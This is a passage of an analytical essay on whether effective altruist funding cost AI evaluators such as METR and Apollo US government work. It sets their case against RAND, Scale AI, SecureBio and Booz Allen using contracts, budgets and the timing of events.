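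The government seems to buy parts of an evaluation, such as question sets and specialist knowledge, and make the overall judgement of a model itself. METR mainly produces overall judgements, so it would be at a disadvantage whoever its donors were. This is an inference from a handful of contracts, but it fits the events of 2026 better than the other explanations.

### Cuts, and how much the evaluators can take on

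Budget cuts also hurt uncontroversial advisers, as would be expected. The research arm of the National Academies, which is not known for effective altruism, lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000, according to the American Institute of Physics. A historian of the Academies called the cancellations "unprecedented".

The White House was also short of staff. By June 2026 David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan and the head of policy for the national cyber director were about to leave. With fewer officials who understood testing, the White House had fewer people who might commission it. Sacks, one of the harshest critics of effective altruist donors, had stopped taking part in daily decisions months before the open campaign against the movement began.

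Little money was available for outside testing. NIST's agreements with the five organisations are capped at $3 million in total and can run for five years, which averages $120,000 a year each. METR has raised far more than that from donors, so it may not have thought a share of the NIST money worth the paperwork. METR also doesn't specialise in biology or chemistry. It is unclear whether METR or Apollo applied.

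Limited capacity also matters, because both evaluators are small and have already committed staff to work inside AI companies. But if it were the main cause, there should be a record of evaluators declining government work, and none is known. Neither cuts nor limited capacity explains why some White House officials distrust the existing groups.

### RAND kept its contracts

Few organisations were criticised more for taking effective altruist money than RAND, which helped with President Biden's AI order. It kept accepting such money afterwards. Open Philanthropy gave it another $2.5 million in May 2025, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). In *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, RAND thanks Coefficient Giving, Longview, Effektiv Spenden and Jaan Tallinn.

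RAND is also METR's partner in Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for the project, including about $17 million for METR. If these ties damaged an organisation's standing, RAND's should have been badly damaged.

RAND was exposed to federal cuts. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, attributed $328 million of RAND's $514 million in receipts for fiscal year 2024 to the federal government, just before Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency began cancelling research contracts. But RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that contracts and grants brought in $426 million in the next fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, the same as the year before. The federal share of its American contracts and grants rose from 89% to 92%. Contributions nearly tripled, to $97 million,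 though the accounts do not show how much of that came from effective altruists.

A bigger award followed in the summer of 2026. The Pentagon gave RAND's National Defense Research Institute a task order worth up to $452 million, or $986 million if every option is exercised, according to the contract notice in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The Pentagon committed no money at the time, so both figures are limits. Within three months, the department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.

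The Pentagon even paid to borrow RAND staff. RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report*, an audited list of its federal awards, includes about $2.4 million from the Defense Department in fiscal year 2025 under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Politico had complained about Horizon's use of that law to place fellows in government, but in RAND's case the government was paying. Part of that fiscal year fell under President Biden.

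RAND's success shows that effective altruist money doesn't disqualify an organisation everywhere in Washington, but the money may still have done harm. RAND has worked for the American military since the 1940s, and most of its federal work has nothing to do with frontier AI. The loss of a small AI project could easily go unnoticed in a total of $426 million. The same audited list shows $1.7 million from the Commerce Department, all from the weather and oceans agency and none from NIST. NIST is where RAND's suspected ties to Open Philanthropy had reportedly worried congressional staff in 2023, so RAND may have lost standing at the agency that matters for AI testing. The accounts and the Pentagon order also predate the September 2026 campaign, so they can't show its effect.

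### Scale AI and Booz Allen

Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly provides training data for AI, has no known effective altruist funding. In February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office, it became the first outside evaluator that the US AI Safety Institute authorised to assess models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale and the institute would jointly write tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding. Companies could choose whether to take the tests and whether to share the results with the government. Scale already had a one-year Defense Department contract to work out how to test language models.

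This looks like the role METR might have wanted, and it went to Scale, which doesn't have METR's donors. But Scale depends on AI developers far more than METR does, since it sells to them and Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. If officials had objected to evaluators' ties to AI companies in general, they probably wouldn't have kept Scale as a partner.

Scale also took more than 20 months after the 2025 announcement to publish its first benchmark under the partnership, in late October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, DualChem, as a test to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. The change from mathematics and coding to chemistry matches the administration's emphasis on national security. The delay suggests that METR and Apollo missed out on less than the announcement implied.

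Booz Allen, the contractor that some people in Washington suggested as an alternative to the existing evaluators, is a useful comparison because the government did punish it. In January 2026 the Treasury cut its contracts with the firm after a former contractor went to prison for leaking the tax information of thousands of wealthy people, including Trump. Hussein (2026), in *Trump's latest retribution hits Booz Allen*, described the decision as consistent with the administration's efforts to exact retribution.

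Two months later, NIST gave Booz Allen an order worth up to $47.1 million to support its research office for computer chips, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The work is unrelated to AI evaluation, but NIST, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. The firm lost its work at one department over a grievance that involved the president personally, but another department still hired it. *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reported that Booz Allen also became a partner of OpenAI in June, to bring secure AI to national security work. Booz Allen would therefore have its own conflict of interest if it were asked to evaluate OpenAI.

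### Europe and California

Other authorities do use METR. According to METR, the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical assistance on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, the subject that least fits CAISI's remit. METR also belongs to the California Cybersecurity Task Force, but this is weaker evidence than a contract because members need not do any particular work.

The European contract is evidence against the idea that METR is too small or too busy to work for a government, and it shows that at least one public authority wanted METR's advice enough to pay for it. It doesn't help much in deciding whether the effective altruist label or the dislike of regulation is the better explanation. The European Union has binding rules for advanced AI models and needs people to help apply them, and its officials have no reason to care about an American argument over effective altruism.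 Either difference could explain why METR has a contract in Brussels and no known one in Washington. Britain, whose institute funds METR, is similar in that its ministers have never campaigned against the movement.

### How much can six organisations show?

| Organisation | Effective altruist donors | Ties to AI companies | Official role before 2025 | Official role since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
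| METR | Some | Free use of models; staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI | NIST consortium; British taskforce | Still in the consortium; British funding; European contract |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy, among others | Generally asks for fees; staff inside OpenAI | NIST consortium; British taskforce | Still in the consortium; part in the International AI Safety Report |
| RAND | Several, but a small share of income | Under 1% of revenue from all private companies | Large federal contracts; drafts for Biden's order | Large federal contracts, including the 2026 Pentagon order |
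| SecureBio | Unclear; works on a cause the movement favours | Evaluator for Anthropic | NIST consortium | NIST agreement to build tests; gone from the consortium by October 2026 |
| Scale AI | None known | Sells to developers; part-owned by Meta | Defense Department testing contract | First authorised outside evaluator; one published benchmark |
| Booz Allen | None known | Partner of OpenAI | Large federal contractor | Lost Treasury contracts; NIST order for chip research support |

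RAND's case shows that an organisation can take effective altruist money and keep its government work. SecureBio may be a second example, but it is uncertain who its donors are. SecureBio reports briefing CAISI staff who were working on biology standards in 2025, so its later absence from the consortium probably doesn't mean that officials had shunned it all along.

The table can't measure a smaller effect. Suppose the label halved a group's chance of winning a suitable contract, from one in two to one in four. If three such groups each applied for a contract, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one won. So the labelled groups could win a contract or two even if the label had seriously harmed them.

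The organisations also differ in many other ways. RAND and Booz Allen have had decades to learn how to win federal contracts, and Scale sells a product that a purchasing officer can easily describe. METR refuses money from the companies it tests, and Apollo was a nonprofit until 2026. The comparison may also make the field's standing with government look better than it is, because organisations that officials quietly dropped are harder to find in public records.

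A fair test would compare two evaluators that had the same skills and company ties but different donors, and that applied for the same work. NIST's five agreements come closest to this, but without a list of unsuccessful applicants, they show only which applicants succeeded.

### Reasons given afterwards

The timing also weakens the claim that the label caused the changes. The institute received its new remit in June 2025, Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI in April 2026, and the export controls on Anthropic followed in June, all before the administration began its open campaign against effective altruism in September 2026. Some officials may have shared the criticism earlier, since Politico published its articles in 2023 and Sacks attacked the donors in November 2025. But no official is known to have given it as a reason for any of these decisions at the time.

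The criticism may have been an attempt to justify a decision already made. According to Forlini, critics of the September campaign called it a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. If they are right, the administration had already chosen fast development and used effective altruism to discredit people who objected. The Pentagon's offer of up to $986 million to RAND supports this reading, because a department that chose contractors by whether they took effective altruist money would have looked hard at RAND first.

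But criticism first used to justify a decision can help cause later ones. Someone at the Commerce Department who suggests hiring METR now has to defend the idea to colleagues who have heard the president call warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy", and may find it easier to suggest Deloitte. Any such effect would show up mainly in decisions made after September 2026, and there has hardly been time for many of those. The Accord, however, calls for external auditors, which gives the companies a reason to hire evaluators whom officials might prefer to avoid.

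Officials can also avoid a group without recording why. The Treasury had to cancel contracts to punish Booz Allen, which everyone could see. METR has no known contract with CAISI to cancel, and an official who decided not to call METR would leave no record. The lack of a document blaming METR's donors is therefore only weak evidence that no official held those donors against it. Internal emails might settle the matter, and the Washington Examiner has already used the Freedom of Information Act to get documents about hiring in the Biden White House. A sensible first step would be to request NIST's correspondence about METR and Apollo and the names of everyone who applied for the chemistry and biology work.
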